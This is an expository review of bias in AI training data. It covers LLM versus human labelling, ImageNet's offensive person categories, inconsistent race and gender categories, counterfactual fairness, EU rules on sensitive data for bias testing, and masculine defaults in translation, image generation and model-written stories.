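Developers increasingly have language models do the labelling, largely because it is cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for training programs to detect hate speech on TikTok. When each source supplied 3,800 labels, those from one of the two models worked at least as well as the human labels. Nearly 25,000 labels from that model cost about a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels and gave better overall results for three of the four programs. These results don't show whose views the model's labels reproduce.

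Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three models rate texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness and measured how often each agreed with annotators of different genders, races and education levels. They found no consistent lean toward any group. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on some tasks and with non-white annotators on another. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over the other all lay between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no lean. The amount of disagreement among the human annotators was a far better predictor than their demographics of whether a model would agree with any of them.

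Brown and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. They divided annotators into white and non-white and did not separate the posts by which group they concerned, so differences like those in *ModelCitizens* could cancel out. The models were also small or mid-sized and from 2024, and the texts were all in English.

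*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a more favourable case for models. The researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of that group. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If *k* annotators make independent errors, the expected squared error of their average is

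*error = bias² + variance / k*

Suppose 40% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman can only answer yes or no, so her answer is a poor estimate of that percentage, even though women's answers average 40%. With four randomly chosen women, the typical error is still about 24 percentage points, and with 50 it is about 7. A model that estimates the percentage as accurately as four women may therefore be a useful substitute for a very small panel, but it is much less accurate than a large one. Asking the model again hardly helps, because it gives nearly the same answer each time and its bias remains.

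In this test, people who guessed a group's opinion did worse than the models and tended to underestimate how many members would object. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders more often overestimated harm, so the direction of outsiders' errors seems to depend on the posts and the question.

Models were less reliable for the groups with the fewest annotators. In a second dataset, one model's errors grew as Amin and colleagues defined the group more narrowly, for example by combining race, gender and education. Its errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most of the models at judging which comments non-binary people and men would see differently. Letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, because it started applying a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

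Some developers ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older woman with a degree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that this predicted individuals' ratings poorly. Xu, Derricks and colleagues found that ratings generated this way matched human ones moderately well, and suggest using them to fill gaps where a group has few annotators. But Amin and colleagues found models least reliable for those groups, so the generated ratings may reflect stereotypes.

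Other developers treat several models as a panel. Wang and colleagues had six models label nearly 100,000 election posts and took the majority vote of the best three. The best combinations of models reached an average alpha of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best sets of human ratings. Models can agree more without being more accurate, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Their errors are then not independent, and adding models reduces the error by less than the formula suggests.

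Shared mistakes may also lean in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model matched human labels for hate speech 86.4% of the time. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and the reverse happened 270 times. Outsiders in *ModelCitizens* showed a similar pattern, more often seeing harm where insiders saw none. A developer would have to ask members of the targeted groups whether they agree with the model or the human annotators, because the counts can't establish this.

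## Race and gender categories in datasets

Annotators choose labels from a list written in advance. If a list of genders contains only "male" and "female", even careful annotators will mislabel every non-binary person as one or the other. A list can also do harm by including categories that don't belong there, and ImageNet is the best-known case.

### The ImageNet "person" categories

ImageNet's makers took their list of categories from WordNet, a database of English that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table", for example. The full ImageNet has 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. In 2009 the makers dropped any category that WordNet's own definition marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many insults had no such mark. The person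 categories then got little attention for a decade. Most researchers used only the 1,000 categories of an annual competition, and three of those describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

In 2019, *Excavating AI*, by the researcher Crawford and the artist Paglen, drew public attention to the remaining categories, which included "Bad Person", "Hypocrite" and "Loser", along with racist and misogynistic slurs. One photograph of a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Another, of a woman asleep on a plane, was labeled "snob".

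Crawford and Paglen argued that political assumptions affect ImageNet's hierarchy and choice of categories as well as its individual labels. For example, the hierarchy divided adult bodies into only male and female, and it placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". They also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload photographs of themselves and see how it classified them.

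The ImageNet team had already begun its own review and had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) report that twelve graduate students went through the person categories and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Some were slurs. Others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", were inoffensive in themselves but could offend if misapplied.

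That left 1,239 categories, many of which people cannot identify from a photograph. Online workers rated how easily each one brought an image to mind, from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more, and Yang and colleagues recommended against training image models on the rest, which included "hobbyist" and "vegetarian".

These categories had pictures because search engines return the most distinctive images for any word. A search for "Bahamian" may return people in traditional costume. An annotator can correctly confirm that each picture shows a Bahamian, but a model trained on the pictures will still learn the stereotype that Bahamians wear traditional costume.

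A model can also be accurate on a category that makes little sense. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories, it was right 89% of the time on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. The pictures were largely of ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from photographs of people. The workers' ratings also had flaws. They gave "daughter" the top score of 5, although a photograph rarely shows whether a woman is someone's daughter. Yang and colleagues suspect that the raters thought of their own daughters.

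The ImageNet team eventually removed 2,702 person categories, leaving about 130 (ImageNet, 2021). Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan as a first step, but doubted that technical corrections would resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Yang and colleagues share some of this doubt, warning that calling a category "safe" means only that the word is inoffensive, not that anyone can or should infer it from a person's appearance. *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a guide to ImageNet by the research project Knowing Machines, reports that despite the removal, "redneck" and many other harmful categories persist in versions that developers use to train large models.

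### Same names, different rules

Many datasets label people by race and gender, often to check whether a system is fair. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues studied how face image datasets define and assign these labels. They found that racial categories varied widely and were loosely defined or not defined at all, and that annotators usually assigned a race by looking at the face. In *How we Teach Computer Vision to See Race and Gender*, Scheuerman (2022) reports that commercial face-analysis software treated gender as binary.

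The same racial category may cover different people in different datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four face datasets that researchers use to test fairness, all of which sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset, assuming it would learn the unwritten rules that the dataset's annotators had followed, and then gave all four classifiers the same faces. The classifier trained on BFW, one of the four datasets, matched 90% of BFW's own labels but an average of only 72% of the labels in the other three.

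Using a version of kappa for several raters, Khan and Fu found that the classifiers agreed most on faces labelled Black (0.78) and least on faces labelled White (0.62). High agreement on a category can hide disagreement about groups within it. When Khan and Fu collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, the classifiers agreed strongly about Gambians (0.89) but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), and almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) but poorly about Filipinos (0.47). Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black and East Asian faces, so people who don't fit the stereotype get inconsistent labels. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 27 to 49 pictures of each group, but the differences are large.

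Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed only because each had seen different faces. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset mostly agreed more than classifiers from different datasets did, although they had seen far fewer faces. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting rules. But thirds of one dataset also contain faces selected in the same way, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. People also find it hard to classify race. In a study of the image collection LAION-400M, two annotators agreed on perceived race with a kappa of only 0.654.

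Fairness researchers have been no more consistent. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) covers 60 papers that mentioned race, from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of a leading conference on fairness in computing. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, had only Black and white or close equivalents. None of the schemes matched the US census exactly. Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled data on multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one left them out.

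Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of categories, and some of the reasons had little to do with race. Some researchers used whatever categories the data came with. Others used two groups because their algorithm could handle only two. In one paper, the researchers had no data on sensitive traits, so they used the first yes-or-no feature in the dataset as a stand-in. Abdu and colleagues point out that using different schemes is not always a fault, because different groups matter in different places. But when a paper gives no reason, readers can't tell whether the researchers thought carefully about the categories or chose them for convenience.

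*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) found that most papers on language used binary categories. Researchers most often identified someone's race by guessing it from their name or looking for explicit words such as "black" and "white".

These habits from the field's early years have continued. In 2025, Brown and colleagues still divided annotators into white and non-white, and Alloula and colleagues did the same with patients. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that "non-white" might mean only Latino people in one dataset and both Black and Latino people in another, so the same model could score differently on the two. American categories also count people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, although many don't see themselves that way and others often don't treat them that way. A developer who tests a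 model with those categories can't tell whether it fails people in this group.

Categories also change meaning between countries. Australians may use "Black" for Aboriginal people, whom Americans would not usually call Black. South Africans put many people of mixed African ancestry in a separate category, "coloured", while Americans would count them as Black. If a developer in one of these countries reuses a dataset from another without knowing who is in its "Black" category, the results may describe the wrong people. Mickel proposes that dataset makers record which categories they chose, why, and how they assigned people to them.

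### Changing one attribute and nothing else

Researchers often test for discrimination by changing a person's group and keeping everything else the same. Economists have done this by sending out résumés under different names, and developers do it by replacing "he" with "she" in a text and comparing a model's answers. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalized the idea by defining a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group.

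Researchers draw a diagram of causes to work out what would have happened if a person's sex had been different. A common example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most people, and it disappeared within departments. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's analysis, sex might affect admission directly, if staff treat men and women differently, or indirectly, through the choice of department. He treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. To measure it, researchers hold the department fixed and ask what would happen if an applicant's sex were different.

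Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this question rests on a mistake about what sex is. Their view is constructivist, meaning that social practices and shared beliefs, and not just bodies, make a group what it is. The argument runs as follows:

1. Separating the direct effect from the indirect one requires modularity. This is the assumption that researchers can change one link in the diagram while every other link, and the meaning of every item, stays the same.
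2. Some links are not causes. A thrown stone causes a window to break, but Sunday Mass and the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is. Philosophers say that such features constitute a thing. If all Catholics went to temple on Saturdays instead, the religion would no longer be the same one.
3. Social practices partly constitute sex as a social category. In our society, being a man or a woman includes being steered towards some subjects and away from others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann put it this way: "Math is a male-y thing."
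4. Changing those practices therefore changes the category itself. Modularity fails, and nobody can isolate the effect of sex "on its own" by holding everything else fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the claim about practices with a thought experiment. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't what we mean by discrimination, since nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Now suppose schools everywhere steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Rejecting them would then be a different and more serious wrong. The bodily trait is the same in both cases, so they conclude that the category we care about must include the practices.

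If they are right, passing a "flip the attribute" test is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Suppose a program scores résumés and takes off five points for a career break. Changing "Peter" to "Petra" doesn't affect the score. But if 40% of women and 10% of men have had a break, women lose an average of two points and men half a point. The tester could also change the career break, the hobbies and the degree subject, but someone would first have to decide which of these are part of being a woman in that society.

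*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal methods, arguing that measures of fairness can mislead when they conflict with the real causes behind the data. At Berkeley, the overall figures suggest bias against women but the departmental figures don't, so anyone choosing between them needs a view of what causes what. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers should state such views openly, but want them to state what makes up a category as well as what it causes.

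Earlier critics had doubted that the parts of a real system can always change separately. Pearl had also replied to them that a model can describe a change nobody could physically make. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the problem isn't practical. If someone removes a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is no longer water, and water's properties don't predict how it will behave. They think the same is true of sex without the practices that give it meaning.

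One can defend the test more modestly, without claiming that it measures the effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can differ from the pattern, as when a Catholic never attends Mass. Similarly, a tester can change the name on a single form. If the score drops, the program treats the two names differently, whatever sex turns out to be. A failed test is therefore still good evidence of unequal treatment, though passing can't rule out discrimination by other routes.

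The earlobe example may also prove less than Hu and Kohler-Hausmann need. It supports the idea that social practices explain why sex discrimination is so serious, but someone could agree with that and still think of sex as a trait to which society has attached those practices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of constructivism to others, and they don't explain how to tell which practices are part of a category and which are its effects.

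### Measuring disparities with contested categories

People who reject a category may still need it to detect unfair treatment. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from people who would all repay, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. Its software wrongly rejects 5% of the large group and 30% of the small one. Without group labels, the bank can discover that the software wrongly rejects 7.5% of applicants overall, but not that members of the small group are six times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

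With labels, the bank can measure the gap, but it must treat a disputed category as a fact about each customer. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) describes this dilemma. A system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality in its data, and one that uses race depends on categories that societies created to rank people. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) adds that fairness research tends to treat racial groups as interchangeable values of a single variable. This hides how each group's treatment differs and can make the categories seem natural.

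Data on race and gender can be dangerous, since a list of customers' ethnicities can leak or help someone target them. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks to whole communities as well as to individuals. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* notes that companies often don't have this data.

Although using flawed race and gender categories and recording none are both errors, the first is easier to correct. Researchers can split or rename a bad category if they keep enough detail about the people in it, but they can't recover a disparity that nobody recorded. They can also use labels for testing without putting them into the model or making them public. Yang and colleagues labelled the gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet pictures but chose not to release the labels. Instead, they planned a web tool that would let users request a more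 balanced set of images.

Choosing which kind of label to use is harder. Asking people how they describe themselves respects their own view, and the makers of FHIBE, a test set of consented photographs, did this. Asking isn't possible for millions of pictures taken from the web. Self-description can also be a poor guide to how others treat someone. Mickel cites research on the 2010 US census in which Puerto Ricans and Dominicans interpreted the race question differently. In the Dominican Republic, people use "Black" to describe Haitians, so a Dominican whom most Americans would see as Black may not choose that answer.

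Labels based on appearance come closer to what a prejudiced employer or police officer reacts to, but they depend on the observer. Khan and Fu cite evidence that observers agree less about people who are neither Black nor White. Mistakes in the labels can also hide a disparity. If a system fails 10% of one group and 20% of another of equal size, and annotators assign a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 12% and 18%, which shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to six. Guessing race from names carries the same risk. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) describes a dispute over whether companies should do this when they have no better data. Supporters want companies to be able to find discrimination, while sceptics object to the errors and to the categories themselves.

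Skin-tone scales avoid naming a race. *Gender Shades* used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Yang and colleagues merged the six groups of a newer measure into light, medium and dark. These scales suit problems with cameras, whose default settings favour lighter skin. They are a weaker substitute for race, because people also judge race by other features. In Latin America, for example, people can see two people with the same skin tone as belonging to different races because of their hair texture and face shape.

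Which labels researchers should collect, if any, depends on the harm they suspect. To test whether a camera exposes faces properly, they need labels for skin tone. To test whether a hiring program reacts to names, they need to know which group employers associate with each name. Self-description is better when researchers want to know how people in a group view or experience a system. Collecting no labels makes sense mainly when the risk of collecting them outweighs the harm a test could reveal, as it might for religion or sexuality in a country that persecutes minorities.

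### EU law on sensitive data for bias testing

European Union law limits which categories of personal data companies can use to test for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so companies can use them in tests under the ordinary rules.

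The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that develop hiring software, use special-category data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI widened the exception. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception, now in *Article 4a*, also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. It applies to systems and models that are not high-risk as well, if their biases are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

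The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system and can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

An organisation may use the data only if this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control who has access and keep the data from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Europe's data protection authorities called for narrow limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reported, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus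 on AI* notes that the final agreement restored the strict necessity standard.

These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they make it harder for an outside team to repeat a company's test on the same data. A company that has deleted its labels may also need to collect them again when it updates its model.

*Article 4a* also states that the wider exception creates no duty to test for bias in the newly covered cases. The rules for high-risk systems require providers to look for bias in their data, but the amendments postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. In late 2026, a company is therefore allowed to collect data on ethnicity to test its hiring software, but these rules don't yet require it to. A company that collects this data must still decide which ethnic groups to list and who will assign people to them, because *Article 4a* doesn't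 specify either.

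## Gender in grammar and in default wording

Dataset makers can rewrite a list of categories, but they have little control over the categories built into the language of their data. A Spanish writer has to give every noun a gender, and an English writer who refers back to someone usually has to choose a pronoun. Language models learn from billions of such choices, most of which people made without thinking.

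Some of these choices come from grammatical gender. In languages such as French, German and Spanish, every noun belongs to a class, such as masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives change to match it. The class may have nothing to do with anyone's sex. In German, for example, *die Person* ("the person") is feminine and *der Mensch* ("the human being") is masculine, though both can refer to anyone (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025). With most German nouns for people, though, the grammatical gender does match the person's, as in *die Lehrerin*, a female teacher.

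Many languages also use masculine forms for everyone, a practice linguists call the masculine generic. In Spanish, *los investigadores* can mean either male researchers or researchers in general, while *las investigadoras* can only mean women. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, examined 1,012 Spanish sentences from news, children's and travel sites and found 363 with gendered references to people. About 60% of those used a masculine form generically. Training data drawn from such text therefore contains far more masculine forms than it would if they referred only to men.

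Writers also add a gender word when someone isn't the gender they expect in a role, though English grammar doesn't require it. This is a kind of reporting bias. For example, "nurse" is the unmarked form, the wording people take as the default, and "male nurse" is the marked form. For most roles the default is a man, so "woman engineer" is a more familiar phrase than "man engineer".

### Translating from a language without "he" and "she"

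The Basque sentence *Medikua nekatuta dago* means "The doctor is tired." Basque has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she", so the sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex. A translator working into Spanish normally has to choose between *El médico está cansado* and *La médica está cansada*. Three of the four words depend on the choice, and either version adds a fact that isn't in the original. A translator working into English doesn't have to choose until the next sentence, when the doctor needs a pronoun.

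Early systems picked one gender, as Google Translate did with the Turkish pronoun *o*. In 2018 Google began to show both translations for Turkish phrases, so *o bir doktor* now gives "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". It later added Persian, Finnish and Hungarian, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. This works well for a single phrase, but a page that mentions ten people of unknown sex would have 1,024 possible versions.

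Researchers began to measure the problem systematically at about the same time. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the first test set, made up of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals someone's sex, such as one where a doctor asks a nurse "to help her". All six systems tested made gender-biased errors in all eight target languages. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian with job statistics and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. It found bias against both sexes, but much more often against women.

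Newer systems still default to men. Murillo and colleagues had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations into Spanish. Fourteen of the systems also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. The bias was most extreme for "housekeeper". Women hold 96.5% of these jobs in the Basque Country, yet masculine forms appeared in Spanish about 24 times as often as the job statistics would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly with feminine forms.

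The translation systems seem to combine a grammatical default with some knowledge or stereotypes about jobs. Spanish and French use the masculine when a person's sex is unknown, but a system that only followed this rule would use the masculine for every occupation, including nursing. Instead, the share of feminine translations rose with the share of women in the job, though the correlation was moderate at best (0.49, for GPT-5 into Spanish). Murillo and colleagues attribute the default to the frequency of masculine forms in training data. However, they didn't examine those data, and some speech translators depart from the patterns in the data they were trained on.

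A machine translation system can also get a person's gender wrong when the source sentence makes it clear. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, gave models pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether a worker was "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both Italian translations had the right gender. They compared three versions of one small model. The original Llama 2 got 13% of the pairs right, a version with further pretraining on translation data got 12%, and a version with instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example tasks and answers, got 37%.

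They then replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to test which gender each version of the model used when the text gave no clue. Among translations where software could detect a gender, 85.3% were masculine for the original model, 85.6% after further pretraining and 75.2% after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women from 23% to 52% but lowered it for men from 78% to 73%, so part of the change was a shift in errors from women to men. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but *ConGA* (2026) also reports that two language models made people of unspecified gender masculine far more often than feminine.

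### Grammatical gender in generated pictures

A translator has to choose a gender because the grammar requires one, whereas the grammar of an image generator's prompt may suggest a gender that the user didn't intend. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GRAMVIS, a set of 200 nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype. For example, the French *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine, although people tend to imagine a man, and the German *der Wildfang* ("tomboy") is masculine.

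The set has 200 nouns, 40 each from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, of which 111 are feminine and 89 masculine. The researchers picked some examples, had four language models suggest more, and kept nouns for which at least three of five annotators saw a conflict between grammar and stereotype. They put each noun into four prompts, such as a request for a photo of a single guard's face at work. They also wrote equivalent prompts in English and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender. Three image generators (DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro) made four pictures for each prompt, or 28,800 in total. Three other models then classified each picture as male, female or neither, and a label counted if at least two agreed.

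With masculine nouns, 73% of the pictures showed men, compared with 22% for the same concepts in English. The difference was statistically significant for all 15 combinations of language and generator. With feminine nouns, 38% of the pictures showed women. The English figure for women is 28% in the paper's abstract but averages about 35% in its detailed results, and elsewhere the paper reports a difference of only 3 percentage points. Grammatical gender therefore had a very large effect for masculine nouns but almost none, on average, for feminine ones.

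That average combines large effects in both directions. Feminine French nouns raised the share of women in Flux's pictures by 38 percentage points, for instance, while feminine German nouns lowered it by 28 points in DALL-E 3's. Only seven of the 15 differences for feminine nouns were statistically significant, and in three of those seven, feminine nouns lowered the share of women. This suggests that grammar alone does not determine the gender of the people pictured.

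Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have already worked to show more women in response to English prompts, especially for occupations and positions of power, which make up most of the feminine nouns. This would leave less room for feminine grammar to raise the share of women. The Chinese results are consistent with this explanation, because only about 20% of the pictures from Chinese prompts showed women, and feminine grammar appears to add 18 percentage points by comparison. But the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The result for feminine nouns evidently depends heavily on which genderless language is used for comparison.

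The large masculine effect should also be interpreted cautiously, because some of the English equivalents explicitly refer to women. The list gives "teenage girl" for the old-fashioned German word *Backfisch*, and defines other masculine nouns as a "female demon" or an "intellectual" woman. If the English prompts used these definitions, they would produce images of women. A generator that failed to interpret the German word might draw a person of any gender, and the difference would look like an effect of grammar.

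The list has other flaws. It gives a masculine article to some feminine nouns, such as the French *sage-femme* ("midwife"), and includes entries that don't name a person, such as "perfume", "ballet" and "air force". Saeed and colleagues repeated the analysis within categories of noun and found that masculine grammar generally still raised the share of men. That rules out some differences in subject matter as an explanation, but it doesn't correct mistranslated words. Only about 15 of the masculine nouns named occupations, so some comparisons rest on very few words.

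Other words in the prompt changed along with the noun. A French prompt for a feminine noun used *une seule* and *engagée* where the masculine version had *un seul* and *engagé*, and one German prompt changed "his task" to "her task". Articles and adjectives are part of how grammatical gender works, so these changes don't invalidate the test, but they mean it measures the combined effect of several gendered words. Many feminine prompts also kept a masculine phrase such as *un humain* ("a human"), which may have weakened their effect.

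Leaving out the pictures classified as "neither" matters less. They made up 5.1% of the pictures from gendered languages and 0.4% of those from English. When Saeed and colleagues included them, the pattern stayed the same, and 5% of the pictures could hardly account for a 51-point difference.

Gnadt and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using text rather than images. They asked eight language models in German to describe an invented person, using either the feminine noun *Person* or the masculine noun *Mensch* in the prompt. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so stereotypes or lost meaning couldn't explain a difference in the results. If half the descriptions came from each word and grammar had no effect, the character's gender would match the word's half the time. It matched 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Grammar therefore seems to influence whom some models imagine,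 but results from these small models don't show how large the effect is in image generators.

Models often, but not always, default to male characters. Four of the models wrote mostly about women and four mostly about men. Claude 3 Haiku made 93% of its characters female.

### "People" and men

English nouns have no grammatical gender, but a neutral word can still have a gendered pattern of use. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) looked for such a pattern in embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of web text from 2017. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men, using cosine similarity, as in the word-association tests described earlier.

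The general words were closer to the words for men. The average difference in similarity was only 0.017, but this was nearly half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.47), which psychologists would call medium. Common words for personality traits and for things people do were also closer to the words for men, but the effects were smaller.

The researchers also found that words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "compassionate", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. Writers thus used words for men in contexts that suited people in general and words for women in more specialised ones, as one would expect if men are the unmarked case.

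The result held when Bailey and colleagues checked a simpler explanation, that "he" has often meant "he or she", by removing masculine generics like this from their lists. It also held in a collection of medical text. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web data. But removing "he" from a list does not remove its influence on the rest of the language, so masculine generics may still have contributed. The researchers suggest comparing languages to test this. Their evidence is about web text and an older kind of model, so it can't establish what a current chatbot will write.

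### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested newer models by asking them to continue a story about a talking animal. In one version, a bear announces that it must go to the river, and the model writes what happens when the bear arrives. The researchers used seven animals, four destinations and several randomness settings. They collected 23,800 stories from six models and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. The software agreed with the researchers' own labels about 95% of the time in a check of 200 stories.

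Only 2.2% of the stories had a feminine main character, while 40.6% had a masculine one. In the other 57.2%, the model called the animal "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the bear". In an earlier survey that the researchers used for comparison, 1,327 people completed nearly the same story, and 13.4% wrote about a feminine animal and 39.9% about a masculine one. The last column below gives the feminine share of the non-neutral stories.

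| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

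The people all wrote about a trip to the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, of which 31.6% were masculine and 2.8% feminine. The models wrote fewer masculine characters than people did, and far fewer feminine ones. The survey went to readers of The Pudding, an online magazine, who don't represent the public, but another sample would have to be very different to close the gap between the people's 13.4% feminine characters and the models' 2.8%.

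Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can erase a group. A developer who wants to avoid stereotypes might train a model to avoid "he" and "she" when a character's sex is unknown. Each story looks harmless on its own, but a child who reads a hundred of them may meet forty male animals and two female ones. Measuring how often the model avoids gender would make the model look fair and hide this imbalance.

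Neutral wording explains only part of the fall in feminine characters, from 13.4% of people's river stories to 2.8% of the models'. Of the models' stories, 65.6% were neutral. If the other 34.4% had had one feminine character for every three masculine ones, as people's stories did, nearly 9% of all the models' stories would have had a feminine character. Greater neutrality therefore accounts for the fall from 13.4% to about 9%, and the rest comes from the models using "he" more often when they gave a character a gender.

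The differences between models support the same conclusion. OLMo 3 used neutral wording by far the most, yet it had the second-highest share of feminine characters, and the split between male and female among its gendered characters was close to the split among people's characters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording least and still wrote hardly any female animals. Making these two models less neutral would probably produce more male characters unless developers also changed how the models choose between "he" and "she".

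### When neutral wording is the better choice

Neutral wording is often accurate. The prompt doesn't give the bear's sex, and "it" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal. When a text concerns a real person whose gender the writer doesn't know, "they" avoids a guess that could be wrong. It also includes people who are neither men nor women, whom an even split between "he" and "she" would leave out. Finkley and colleagues support such inclusive language but don't regard the models' habit as an example of it, because only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal.

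However, readers may assume that a character described in neutral wording is male. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which people described more men than women when asked to think of a person. In the survey, the prompt didn't give the animal's sex, and three quarters of the people who assigned one made it male. Readers might likewise picture many of the models' "neutral" bears as male, which would strengthen the argument about erasure, but Finkley and colleagues didn't test this.

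The best wording depends on whether the text refers to a real person, whose gender it could get wrong. A translator who alternates between "he" and "she" for real doctors will misdescribe many of them, so neutral wording or two versions is better. An invented bear has no sex until the writer gives it one, so a model can vary its choice without misrepresenting anyone. Finkley and colleagues recommend such variation for fiction, with a more even distribution that also includes non-binary and ambiguous characters. The survey is a poor target because it reflects human stereotypes, so someone still has to decide what distribution to aim for.

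### Whether post-training is responsible

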